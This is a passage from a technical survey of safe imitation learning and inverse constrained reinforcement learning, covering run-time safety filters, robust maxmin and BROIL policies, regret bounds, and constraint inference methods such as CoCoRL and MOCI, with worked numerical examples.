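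A weighted penalty can't guarantee that the policy meets the bound. Suppose the expert's action is 2 and only actions up to 1 are safe. If the learner minimises the squared distance to 2 plus λ times the squared distance to the safe range, it chooses 1 + 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1.09 for λ = 10 and 1.01 for λ = 100. Cao and Borrelli prove that the learner exceeds the limit for any finite weight whenever closer imitation would push it past the edge of the safe range. Larger weights also require smaller steps.

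They tested the method on a simulated racing car. The expert was fast but left the permitted limits in 26% of episodes. The filter accepted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centreline without leaving a slightly narrowed track.

| Controller | Violating episodes | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter at run time | 0% | 5.219 |
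| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Self-adjusting multiplier, two settings | 12.8% and 15.6% | 5.178 and 5.201 |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Alternating steps reduced violations from 15.3% to 1.0% without slowing the car. The self-adjusting multiplier hardly improved on plain imitation. The 1.0% is 7 of 720 episodes, and all 7 came from two of the six training runs, so results can differ noticeably between runs.

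The theory does not explain this success. Cao and Borrelli prove only that, for states in the training data, the network's actions approach the safe sets if each correction step moves them consistently in the right direction. In racing, the filter changed the action in just 6–7.5% of the states used for correction, and most of the effect of each correction was on states that needed none. The improvement seems to have come from the data. During training, the expert labelled states that the learner had reached, and a safer learner reached more useful ones. A new network trained by plain imitation on the data from an alternating run violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for a network trained on data from a plain run.

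The method therefore needs a model good enough for the filter and an expert who can label new states, so recordings alone are not enough. It aims for zero violations and has no setting for p*. Testing is the only way to find out how close it gets to zero.

### Correcting actions at run time

The designer can also leave the filter on after training. Researchers often call this kind of filter a shield, especially when it computes the permitted actions from a formal model. Its protection doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, as long as the model behind it is right. In the racing experiment, filtering the expert removed all its violations and added 0.05 seconds to a lap. Cao and Borrelli recommend a run-time filter as a fallback even for their own method.

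A filter can take the agent into states it never learned to handle. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) analyses this with a car that should follow another at a constant distance. The learned policy occasionally drifts too close, but it has also learned how to recover. A filter added after training blocks the dangerous approach and sends the car onto the side strip instead. No training data covers the side strip, so the car stays there. If the chance of drifting is 0.1% per step, the car spends about 5 of its first 100 steps stuck and about 19 of its first 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the time spent stuck.

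Geiger and Straehle prove that the loss from a filter used only at run time can grow with the square of the run's length. If the filter is also active during training, the policy learns to avoid awkward corrections or recover from them, and the loss grows only in proportion to the length, provided imitation succeeds to within a fixed error. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is always safe and that the filter would never change their actions.

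Their own filter divides the possible actions into boxes. An action counts as safe if the car could follow it with emergency braking or an evasive manoeuvre and avoid a collision, whatever the other drivers do. To decide whether a whole box is safe, the program checks one action in it and uses a limit on how fast the danger can change as the action changes. It leaves actions in safe boxes alone and maps each unsafe box onto the nearest safe one. If the program finds no safe box at the next step, the car carries out the manoeuvre it has already checked. This works for two controls, acceleration along and across the road, but the number of boxes grows too fast with the number of controls for the method to work on a robot with many joints.

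On recordings of real highway traffic, GAIL crashed or left the road in 11–13% of runs, and a version with a penalty for collisions did so in 11–22%. No run with the filter crashed or left the road, whether or not the filter had been active in training. The filter made imitation somewhat less accurate. The average distance from the human driver's path over four seconds was 0.44–0.47 for GAIL, 0.57–0.60 with the filter active throughout, and 0.59–0.60 with the filter only at run time. Training with the filter therefore hardly helped, though four seconds may be too short for the predicted loss to build up. The tests also left out cars behind the learner and replayed the other drivers' recorded movements, so no other driver reacted to the learner.

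A filter that plans for the worst case would reject every action available to the robot on the narrow path beside the ditch. A shield for that robot has to use probabilities and track how much risk it can still allow. At the fork between the short and long routes, for example, it could allow the 44.4% mixture and then cap the probability of an unsafe outcome at 20% on the short route and 2% on the long one.

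## Choosing a policy that is good under every plausible reward

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations on grass and gravel, and its new site also has patches of an unfamiliar red surface. The demonstrations fit a reward under which red is harmless just as well as one under which it is disastrous. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) studies a similar situation, in which a designer writes a reward for a training world without lava and the robot then encounters lava. The robot treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. Together with risk-averse planning, this kept the robot away from the lava even when no feature marked it.

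### Rewards consistent with the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning always leaves many rewards possible. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, keep all those under which the expert does reasonably well. A weight vector w, with every entry between −1 and 1, is consistent with the expert if

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π

Here ε is the largest shortfall from the optimum that the designer thinks the expert might have. The learner then looks for the policy whose lowest return over the consistent rewards is as high as possible:

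max over π, min over consistent w, of w·μ(π)

This is called the maxmin policy. Experts who worked in different environments can all contribute, because each adds conditions on the same weights.

Huang and colleagues give an example with two routes and two rewards, here called A and B. The expert takes the top route, and ε is 25. Under B, the expert earns 20 less than it would on the best route, which is within ε, so B is consistent.

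| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Lowest return | Largest loss against the expert | Largest loss against the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Top one time in three | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Apprenticeship learning picks the top route because the bottom route does worse than the expert under A. The maxmin policy takes the bottom route. The two methods still choose different routes with a smaller ε if the true reward can be a blend of A and B. At ε = 10, B is ruled out, but a blend of one-third A and two-thirds B is not, and the top route earns only 80 under that blend.

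The last column measures regret, the return lost by not following the best policy for the true reward. Minimising the largest regret selects the mixture. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues for this criterion when training leaves the goal ambiguous. It proves that an agent that approximately maximises expected value in training may still pursue the wrong goal later, and that approximately minimising the largest expected regret prevents this. In its grid experiments, current regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

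Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how uninformative the demonstrations are by the smallest worst-case loss any policy can achieve. In the route example, with regret as the loss, this is 6.7. A designer who can tolerate a loss of only 5 needs more information about the reward, because no policy can guarantee a loss that low.

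### Finding the maxmin policy

The problem can be written as a linear program that maximises z subject to z ≤ w·μ for every consistent w, where μ must be the feature expectations of some policy. There are infinitely many consistent rewards, so a solver cannot list all the conditions. Huang and colleagues use the ellipsoid method, which needs only a test that either accepts a proposed solution or returns a condition that the solution violates.

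The ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid, tests its centre and uses each violated condition to cut away a part that cannot contain the answer. To test a reward, the algorithm solves the MDP with that reward. If the best policy beats the expert by more than ε, the reward is inconsistent, and that policy supplies the violated condition. Testing whether some policy can produce a given μ also reduces to solving MDPs, with various rewards. To test z, the algorithm finds the worst consistent reward for μ and checks that μ earns at least z under it. This approach finds the exact maxmin policy in polynomial time, but it is slow because many of the tests run an ellipsoid search of their own.

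The policy with the highest worst-case return may be a mixture of policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent that picks the first of two actions with probability x has a worst-case return of min{x, 1−x}/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, choosing between the actions with equal probability raises the worst-case return to 5, from 0 for always taking the same action.

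The faster method, follow the perturbed leader, is a repeated game between a player who picks policies and an opponent who picks rewards. In each round:

1. The first player adds up all the rewards chosen so far, adds some random noise and finds the optimal policy for the total.
2. The opponent adds up the feature expectations of the policies chosen so far, adds noise and finds the consistent reward that gives the total the lowest value.

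After T rounds, the learner returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The noise keeps either player from being too predictable. With k features and probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the mixture's worst-case return is below the best possible by at most

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the error. The proof assumes that each feature's total is at most 1, so the discounted totals must first be rescaled. With five features, 5,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.8. If each state has only one of the features, rescaled returns lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take nearly 12 million rounds. In practice the method was much faster. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

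### Tests with unfamiliar terrain

Huang and colleagues built an expert policy in a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, which gave rewards between −0.5 and −0.1 per step, and a goal with a reward of 10. They set ε to 0.5. The maxmin agent then had to reach the goal in a 50 × 50 grid where a fifth of the cells had a new type of terrain. They ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500. Over 100 runs, the agent never entered the new terrain, and it otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A baseline agent that knew the true rewards of the first four types and drew the fifth reward at random from −1 to 0 often crossed the new terrain. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maxmin agent sometimes entered the new terrain, though much less than the baseline.

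This shows that the algorithm works as intended, but outperforming the other agent is easy, because an agent that guesses the penalty for crossing unfamiliar ground will sometimes guess too low. The tests also used only maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every consistent reward, so they leave out sites where the task may not be worth the risk.

A second experiment used cart-pole with a blue and a yellow stretch of track. The expert in one recording environment lost 2 points for each step in the blue stretch, and the expert in the other gained 2 for each step in the yellow stretch. The agent had to balance the pole with both stretches present. After learning from the first expert alone, it stayed in a narrow range slightly right of the centre and avoided both stretches. After learning from both experts, it also moved into the yellow stretch. The second expert's data thus removed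 an unnecessary restriction that had kept the agent from earning points there.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations makes agents too cautious. A car that sees a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes. But a maxmin policy would be just as cautious for a vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern, where a mistake would do much less harm.

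The worst case is also somewhat arbitrary. If the expert never encountered a feature, the demonstrations don't limit how bad it can be, so its worst weight is the lowest one the designer allows. Changing that limit from −1 to −10 would make the agent accept a much longer detour to avoid the feature, on the same evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make a similar criticism of the usual limits of −1 and 1, and propose averaging over the rewards consistent with the demonstrations instead. They show that a uniform average over that range is also biased, because it makes some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstration, and they derive averages without this bias. Return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for the average reward.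 That policy can still do very badly under an unlikely reward.

Brown and colleagues combine the two approaches. They start with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to each reward. This method assumes the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the highest expected return available after that action and β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. If A and B are equally likely at first and β = 0.12, seeing the expert take the top route once raises the probability of A to 0.90.

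Their method, BROIL, then maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst 1 − α of rewards)

The second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The designer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and α, usually 0.9 or more.

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the top route averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97. For α = 0.9, its average over the worst tenth is 70. The bottom route earns 90 either way. The top route is better when 97λ + 70(1 − λ) > 90, which means λ must be above 20/27, or about 0.74. For α = 0.8, the top route averages 85 over the worst fifth, so the threshold for λ falls to about 0.42.

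If the expert takes the top route a second time, the probability of A rises to 0.988. The top route's average over the worst tenth is then 96.5, so BROIL chooses it for every λ. The maxmin policy is still the bottom route however often the expert repeats the choice, because repeating it doesn't rule out any reward. BROIL makes better use of the evidence if the assumed β is right. If β is too high, a couple of mistakes by the expert can make the learner nearly certain of the wrong reward.

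BROIL can also measure performance relative to the expert. The top route then scores 0 under both rewards, while the bottom route scores −10 with probability 0.9 and +20 with probability 0.1. The top route is better for every λ, so the choice of whether to measure relative to the expert can matter more than the choice of λ.

Brown and colleagues tested both versions of BROIL on a small grid, where a single demonstration showed some preference for white cells over red ones. At λ = 0, the version that measures performance relative to the expert avoided red cells. The other took a shortcut through a red cell because white cells might also have negative rewards, and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. Robust planning therefore doesn't always avoid unfamiliar states. Both versions beat maximum entropy learning and the linear program of Syed and colleagues, but all the methods were judged by return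 over the same inferred rewards that BROIL optimises.

### Larger problems and unreliable tails

BROIL solves a linear program over visit counts, so it needs a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) train a neural network on the same objective by trial and error. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and a region it had never entered in the demonstrations sometimes lay in the way. The learner saw five comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, which left the region's weight in the reward anywhere between −1 and 1, with a positive average. A policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region. The robust policy, trained with λ = 0.15, spent 1.7 steps there and slightly longer at the target. In two other tests, the researchers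 reported results for the best λ they had tried, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ this way. Training was also sometimes unstable when λ was close to zero.

"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" also compares its method, BROIL, with risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which averages over the worst runs under a single reward. RAIL guards against chance bad outcomes in the environment, while BROIL guards against misunderstanding the task. A policy can handle one of these risks well and the other badly.

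The worst tenth of rewards is also hard to estimate. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) developed a fast approximation of the reward probabilities that works even on video games with raw images. They compared it with a slow, nearly exact method on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, scaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100. With the slow method, planning for the worst tenth raised the average return over that tenth from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered expected return by 4.4 points. With the fast one, it raised the average by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered expected return by 16.8 points. In an older approximation, the ranges that should have contained 90% of the true rewards contained only 52%, so a designer who relied on them would greatly underestimate the risk.

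### Bounding the loss from a misunderstood reward

A designer can also take any finished policy and estimate how much return it might lose, instead of optimising for the bad cases. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a three-step procedure to compare the policy with the best policy for the expert's unknown reward, a stricter standard than the expert's own performance.

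1. Sample many rewards from the probabilities that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the policy's regret.
3. Sort the results and read off a value slightly above the chosen percentile.

The margin in step 3 allows for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples, the 95th percentile would be roughly the 950th smallest value. The procedure uses the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the percentile is not underestimated.

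On 200 random 9 × 9 grids, this gave an average bound of 0.94 from a single demonstration and 0.13 from nine. The true regret was below the bound in 98% of cases. An earlier bound, which covers every possible reward as Abbeel and Ng's does, was 143 from one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

A driving test shows that the difference can affect safety. Brown and Niekum recorded one collision-free drive with random lane changes and used it to rank three policies.

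| Policy | Collisions | Bound over all rewards | Bound over likely rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims at cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The bound over all rewards depends on the largest difference between the policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's. Keeping to the right lane produces a bigger difference than hitting cars, so this bound ranks the safest policy last. The bound over likely rewards ranks the policies correctly because it accounts for what the demonstrator did when another car was in the way.

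The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. The bound was often too low when 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the learner assumed a nearly perfect expert. The bound also relies on the features and the transition model.

These bounds can guide the collection of further demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses them to judge whether a robot has seen enough, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) collects demonstrations from states where the possible loss is largest. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that a large loss from one state may come from a mistake much later in the run, where a demonstration would be more useful. Their method picks the starting state whose demonstration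 should reveal most about where the policy goes wrong. It aims for a policy whose regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy meets this target if, with that probability, its choice in every state loses less than ε(1−γ), which is 0.1 for ε = 1 and γ = 0.9. They give the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning from imperfect experts, for problems with finitely many states and actions.

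### Adding the limit on unsafe states

None of these methods limits the probability of entering a state that the designer has labelled unsafe. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". Huang and colleagues allow no weight below −1, so a single step in an unsafe state lowers the return by at most 1. A 20% chance of one such step lowers the expected return by at most 0.2, even under the worst reward, and a modest shortcut could make up for that.

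The designer can add the limit as a separate constraint, by solving the maxmin problem over the visit counts xₜ(s,a) of the earlier step-by-step program:

maximise z, subject to

z ≤ w·Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ φ(s) xₜ(s,a) for every consistent w

together with that program's flow equations and its limit p* on the unsafe probability. For BROIL, the designer keeps the flow equations and the safety limit and replaces z with the weighted sum of the two averages, which also fits in a linear program. In follow the perturbed leader, the first player has to choose the best policy that meets the bound. Every policy in the final mixture then meets it, and so does the mixture.

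Suppose the top route enters an unsafe state in 2% of runs and the bottom route in 20%, and p* is 10%. The unconstrained maxmin policy always takes the bottom route, so it exceeds the 10% bound. With the constraint, the robot has to take the top route at least 55.6% of the time, and its lowest return falls from 90 to 78.9.

The safety limit can also affect which rewards count as consistent. Suppose that under the true reward the top route earns 60 and the bottom route 90, and the expert takes the top route because the bottom one is too dangerous. The expert earns 30 less than the best route, so with ε = 25 the learner discards the true reward, and the learner's guarantee no longer covers that reward. If the expert was following the same safety rule, the learner should compare the expert only with policies that meet the safety limit. The best of these earns 73.3, so the shortfall is 13.3 and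 the true reward stays in the set.

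## Inferring the constraints when unsafe states are not labelled

A limit on the probability of entering unsafe states is useful only if the designer can say which states are unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe distance to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather. Few people could write that rule down, but experienced drivers follow it, so recordings of their driving contain some evidence of it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to infer such constraints from demonstrations.

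### Forbidding what the expert avoids

ICRL alternates between planning and inference.

1. Find the best policy for the task under the constraints inferred so far. At first there are none.
2. Compare where this policy goes with where the expert goes.
3. Forbid something that the policy uses and the expert avoids.
4. Repeat until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

The learner needs a reward to plan with in step 1. Most ICRL methods assume that the expert's reward is given and only the constraints are unknown, so they don't solve the problem when both are unknown.

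Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can reach a depot by four paths: 4 steps across a red patch, 5 through mud, 6 on pavement, or 10 through long grass. The expert always takes the paved path. Many ICRL methods model the expert as slightly random, taking each permitted path with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Forbidding a surface removes its path and makes the remaining paths more likely.

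| Forbidden surfaces | Probability of the paved path | Gain in log-likelihood per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | |
| Red patch | 26.8% | 1.09 |
| Red patch, mud | 98.2% | 1.30 |
| Red patch, mud, grass | 100% | 0.02 |

The learner forbids the red patch first because forbidding the mud alone would raise the probability only to 11.9%.

Forbidding a place that the expert never visited can't lower the likelihood of the demonstrations. A learner that only maximised likelihood could therefore forbid every such place, so practical methods stop adding constraints when the gain in likelihood falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, this learner would leave the grass open, even if the grass hides a ditch. The evidence for a constraint is stronger when the path it blocks would otherwise be attractive, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence of a danger far from any good route.

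The designer can use the inferred surfaces as the "unsafe" labels in a PCTL requirement and choose the bound p* separately. This works poorly if the expert sometimes enters unsafe states by bad luck. Some methods consider only unvisited states as candidates for the unsafe label, so they could not label the ditch unsafe if the demonstrations included a single slip into it. The expert in Zhou and Li's grid had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, so a representative sample of its runs would have led these methods to treat some of the cells that the learner most needed to avoid as safe.

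### A dislike and a prohibition can produce the same path

Now suppose the learner knows neither the reward nor the constraints, and the only choices are the paved path and the short path across the red patch. The expert may avoid the red patch because a rule forbids it, or because the expert dislikes crossing it, with a penalty of 5 points. The penalty would reduce the short path's total reward to −4 − 5 = −9, below the paved path's −6, so the expert would take the paved path under either explanation.

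The difference matters at a new site where the paved path takes 12 steps. A robot that inferred the prohibition takes the paved path, while one that inferred the dislike crosses the red patch because −9 is better than −12. Crossing is a serious mistake if the patch is dangerous. Inferring a prohibition when there was only a dislike makes the robot take needless detours, or give up when the red patch is the only way through.

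Randomness in the expert's behaviour helps a little. With a penalty of 5 points, an expert who chooses paths by the exponential rule would cross the patch in 4.7% of runs. The chance of seeing no crossing in 100 runs would be 0.8%, so a learner that saw none could reject a 5-point penalty. With a penalty of 10 points, the expert would cross in only 0.03% of runs, and 100 runs would contain no crossing 97% of the time. More data can rule out a small penalty, but a large enough one always remains possible.

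ICRL avoids this ambiguity by assuming a reward function. Suppose the assumed reward subtracts 1 point per step on every surface and depends on nothing else. An expert who takes a longer route must then be obeying a constraint. But if the expert actually dislikes the red patch and the assumed reward omits this, the learner will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist.

### Staying within what safe demonstrators have done

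Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), uses demonstrations without determining what is forbidden. It learns from several demonstrators, each pursuing a different unknown reward. The demonstrators need not be good at their tasks, but they must all satisfy the same unknown limits on expected costs. Each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.

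The learner first estimates each demonstrator's feature expectations, which give a point in feature space. It then takes the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. When it gets a reward for a new task, it looks for the best policy whose feature expectations lie inside the hull.

Every policy inside the hull is safe, and the proof is short. Let μᵢ be the feature expectations of demonstrator i, and let v and d be the weights and the limit of any one of the true constraints. A policy π in the hull has μ(π) = Σλᵢμᵢ, where the λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Its expected cost is therefore

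v·μ(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ (v·μᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ d = d

The inequality holds because every demonstrator meets the limit. The argument covers all the constraints at once, so the learner doesn't need their number, weights or limits. It also covers a bound on the unsafe probability if that probability is a weighted sum of the features. The hull gives no protection against dangers that the features don't capture.

Suppose the features are the expected discounted totals for collisions and speeding, and three safe demonstrators have the values (0.02, 0.4), (0.08, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.2). Their hull is a triangle. Writing x for collisions and y for speeding, its three sides are

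3y − 25x ≤ 0.7

70x − 3y ≤ 2.9

20x + 3y ≥ 1.6

Each side of the triangle is a limit on an expected total, so the triangle defines a constrained MDP that standard solvers can handle. Lindner and colleagues call this the inferred CMDP. Its constraints describe the triangle and need not resemble the real rules. For instance, the first constraint allows drivers who have more collisions to speed more.

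The learner rejects a policy at (0.03, 0.95), because 3 × 0.95 − 25 × 0.03 = 2.1, which is above 0.7. The policy may well be safe. It has fewer than half the collisions of the second demonstrator, and it meets both limits if they are 0.1 for collisions and 1 for speeding. But the demonstrations are also consistent with a speeding limit of 0.9, which the policy would exceed. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is certain to be safe.

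If every demonstrator is optimal for some reward that is linear in the features, the learner can also identify some policies as unsafe. The policy at (0.089, 1.02) lies beyond the second demonstrator, away from the other two. Any linear reward that ranks the second demonstrator above the others ranks this policy higher still, so that demonstrator would have chosen it if the constraints had allowed it. The policy at (0.03, 0.95) does not lie beyond any demonstrator in this way, so its safety remains unknown.

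The hull also excludes a policy at (0.01, 0.1), which has fewer collisions and less speeding than any demonstrator, because CoCoRL's input doesn't include the fact that both features are harmful. A designer who knows this could accept every policy that has no more of either feature than some point in the hull. The proof would still hold, since lowering a harmful feature can't raise any cost. This rule would still exclude the policy at (0.03, 0.95), because no demonstrator speeds that much.

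CoCoRL needs a reward for the new task, though not the demonstrators' rewards. If that reward is linear in the same features, the best point in the hull is a corner, and every corner is a demonstrator, so the agent can do no better than copy that demonstrator. It can gain from doing something new only if the reward depends on things the hull leaves free, such as the destination. CoCoRL therefore suits a designer who can specify the task but not the safety rules. An agent with no reward would need some other goal to pursue inside the hull.

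### How many runs and how many demonstrators

Like the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, CoCoRL has to estimate feature expectations from recorded runs. Suppose there are d features, n true constraints and k demonstrators. According to Lindner and colleagues, a policy in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each demonstrator supplies more than

d · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ))

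runs. With d = 2, n = 1, k = 3, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 2 × 4.094/0.002, or about 4,095 runs per demonstrator.

The true requirement is higher because the proof contains a slip. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which depends on the square of the range over which one run can vary, and the paper leaves the range unsquared. A cost between 0 and 1 per step adds up to at most 1/(1−γ) = 10 over a run. The corrected requirement is

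log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

which is 4.094/0.0002, or about 20,500 runs per demonstrator. The looser range that the paper uses, d/(1−γ), would give about 81,900.

Even then, ε = 0.1 is a poor guarantee for the triangle above, where no demonstrator's collision total exceeds 0.08. If the true limit on collisions were 0.1, the learned policy's total could reach 0.2. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about two million runs per demonstrator. Real collision totals vary far less than the bound allows for, so fewer runs would probably be enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how many. A designer who wants no excess over the limit can draw a confidence region around each estimate and keep only the points that lie in the hull for every possible position of the true values within those regions. With few runs, there may be no such points.

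The number of demonstrators determines how much reward the agent gives up for safety. If the demonstrators are exactly optimal for linear rewards, each one reveals a corner of the true safe set. When that set has 4 corners, the theorem shows that 349 demonstrators are enough for a 95% chance that the agent does as well as the best safe policy on a new reward of the same kind. With 100 corners, the number rises to about 15,200. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, which is a strong reason to use few features, even though omitting any of them may hide a danger.

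### Why one shared penalty may not exist

Lindner and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that there may be no single penalty that all the demonstrators share and that the learner could add to the reward of any new task, even if the learner knows every demonstrator's reward exactly.

The proof reuses the example from Proposition 1, where the only safe policy chooses each of two actions half the time. That policy is optimal only if both actions are worth the same after subtracting the penalty. For the first demonstrator, both actions are worth 1 point, so the penalty must be the same for both. For the second demonstrator, the first action is worth 0 points and the second is worth 1, so the penalty on the second action must be 1 point larger. No single penalty works for both demonstrators.

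The right penalty weight depends on how much reward the agent could gain by breaking the limit. In the earlier two-route example, a weight of 5.56 offset the advantage of the short route. If a new task doubled that advantage, the weight would have to be 11.1, and a robot that kept the old weight would always take the dangerous route. A constrained solver recomputes the weight for each task.

Proposition 2 matters most for limits that permit some risk. If the agent must never enter certain states and can always avoid them, a large enough penalty enforces that rule for every task whose rewards stay within a known range.

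### Grid and driving tests

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on the 10 × 10 grids where maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning never learned a safe policy. Each grid had 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on visits, and they ran each test 100 times. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. One version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning was given the demonstrators' true rewards and had to infer only a shared penalty, so we would expect it to fail based on Proposition 2.

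A more informative comparison is with a program that keeps a perfect copy of every demonstrator's policy and picks the best copy for each new reward. It matched CoCoRL exactly on the original grids and when the goals moved. The two differed only when the dynamics changed, from 20% of moves going in a random direction in the training grids to none in the test grids. The copied policies then broke the limits. CoCoRL stayed safe because it replanned with the new transition probabilities, keeping the feature totals inside the hull. The safety proof still applies after such a change if some policy in the new environment can reach the hull.

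The second test used a simulated four-way intersection, with synthetic demonstrators that had different destinations and driving styles. The true constraints allowed speeding in 20% of steps, driving too close to other cars in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and collisions in 5%, so even a policy that crashed fairly often could count as safe. The researchers built the hull from only these four features to keep the number of demonstrations manageable.

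With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards. It learned to drive straight ahead after seeing only left and right turns, which imitation learning could not do. After learning from demonstrations in defensive traffic, it also stayed safe among aggressive drivers, while the imitated policies became unsafe. In the original setting, the imitated policies did better than CoCoRL because they were perfect copies, whereas CoCoRL had to search for a policy.

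When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes couldn't find a policy inside it, and the program fell back on a default controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Some of CoCoRL's safety record therefore comes from runs in which the car didn't attempt the task. Lindner and colleagues report that every policy the optimiser found inside the hull met the true constraints. The fallback also requires a designer to know at least one safe policy in advance, much as CEGAL does.

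### Inferring the reward and the constraints together

A learner that is given no reward function has to infer both the reward and the constraints. Liu and colleagues list several methods that attempt this, each of which adds an assumption to resolve the ambiguity between the two.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a task is a series of subgoals, each with its own constraints. In their model, the expert wants only to reach the next subgoal, so the learner must attribute a detour around the red patch to a constraint. This is reasonable for a robot arm moving between fixed positions, but if a driver preferred scenic roads, the learner would mistake that preference for a set of constraints.

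In *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, Liu and Zhu (2022) use maximum likelihood to learn from several experts who affect one another. They assume a model of how likely an expert is to behave in each possible way, and choose the reward and constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. This can distinguish a prohibition from a mild dislike if the model of the expert's randomness is right.

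In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), Jang, Song and Park assume that the expert maximises the sum of a task reward and a penalty. This sum can be split into a reward and a penalty in many ways, so they prefer a split in which optimising each part alone would lead to very different behaviour. The learner can then reuse the penalty on a new task. Proposition 2 shows that the right penalty for one task may be too weak for another, which limits how well this reuse can work.

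*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method that assumes experts have different goals but obey the same constraints. The demonstrations come from several types of expert and are not labelled by type. MOCI estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each type, updates each type's reward weights, and then forbids the unvisited cell whose removal most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. It repeats these steps until removing any further cell would not increase the likelihood by more than a set threshold.

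In a 6 × 6 grid, one type of expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 10 runs of each type, MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several harmless cells that neither type had visited.

The test doesn't show that MOCI can distinguish states that experts are forbidden to enter from states they dislike. Water was a terrain type with its own reward weight, and MOCI inferred both that water was forbidden and that each expert gave it a negative weight. Both inferences were correct, since water was forbidden and the experts' true rewards for it were negative. Experts who were allowed to enter water but disliked it enough would have produced nearly the same demonstrations.

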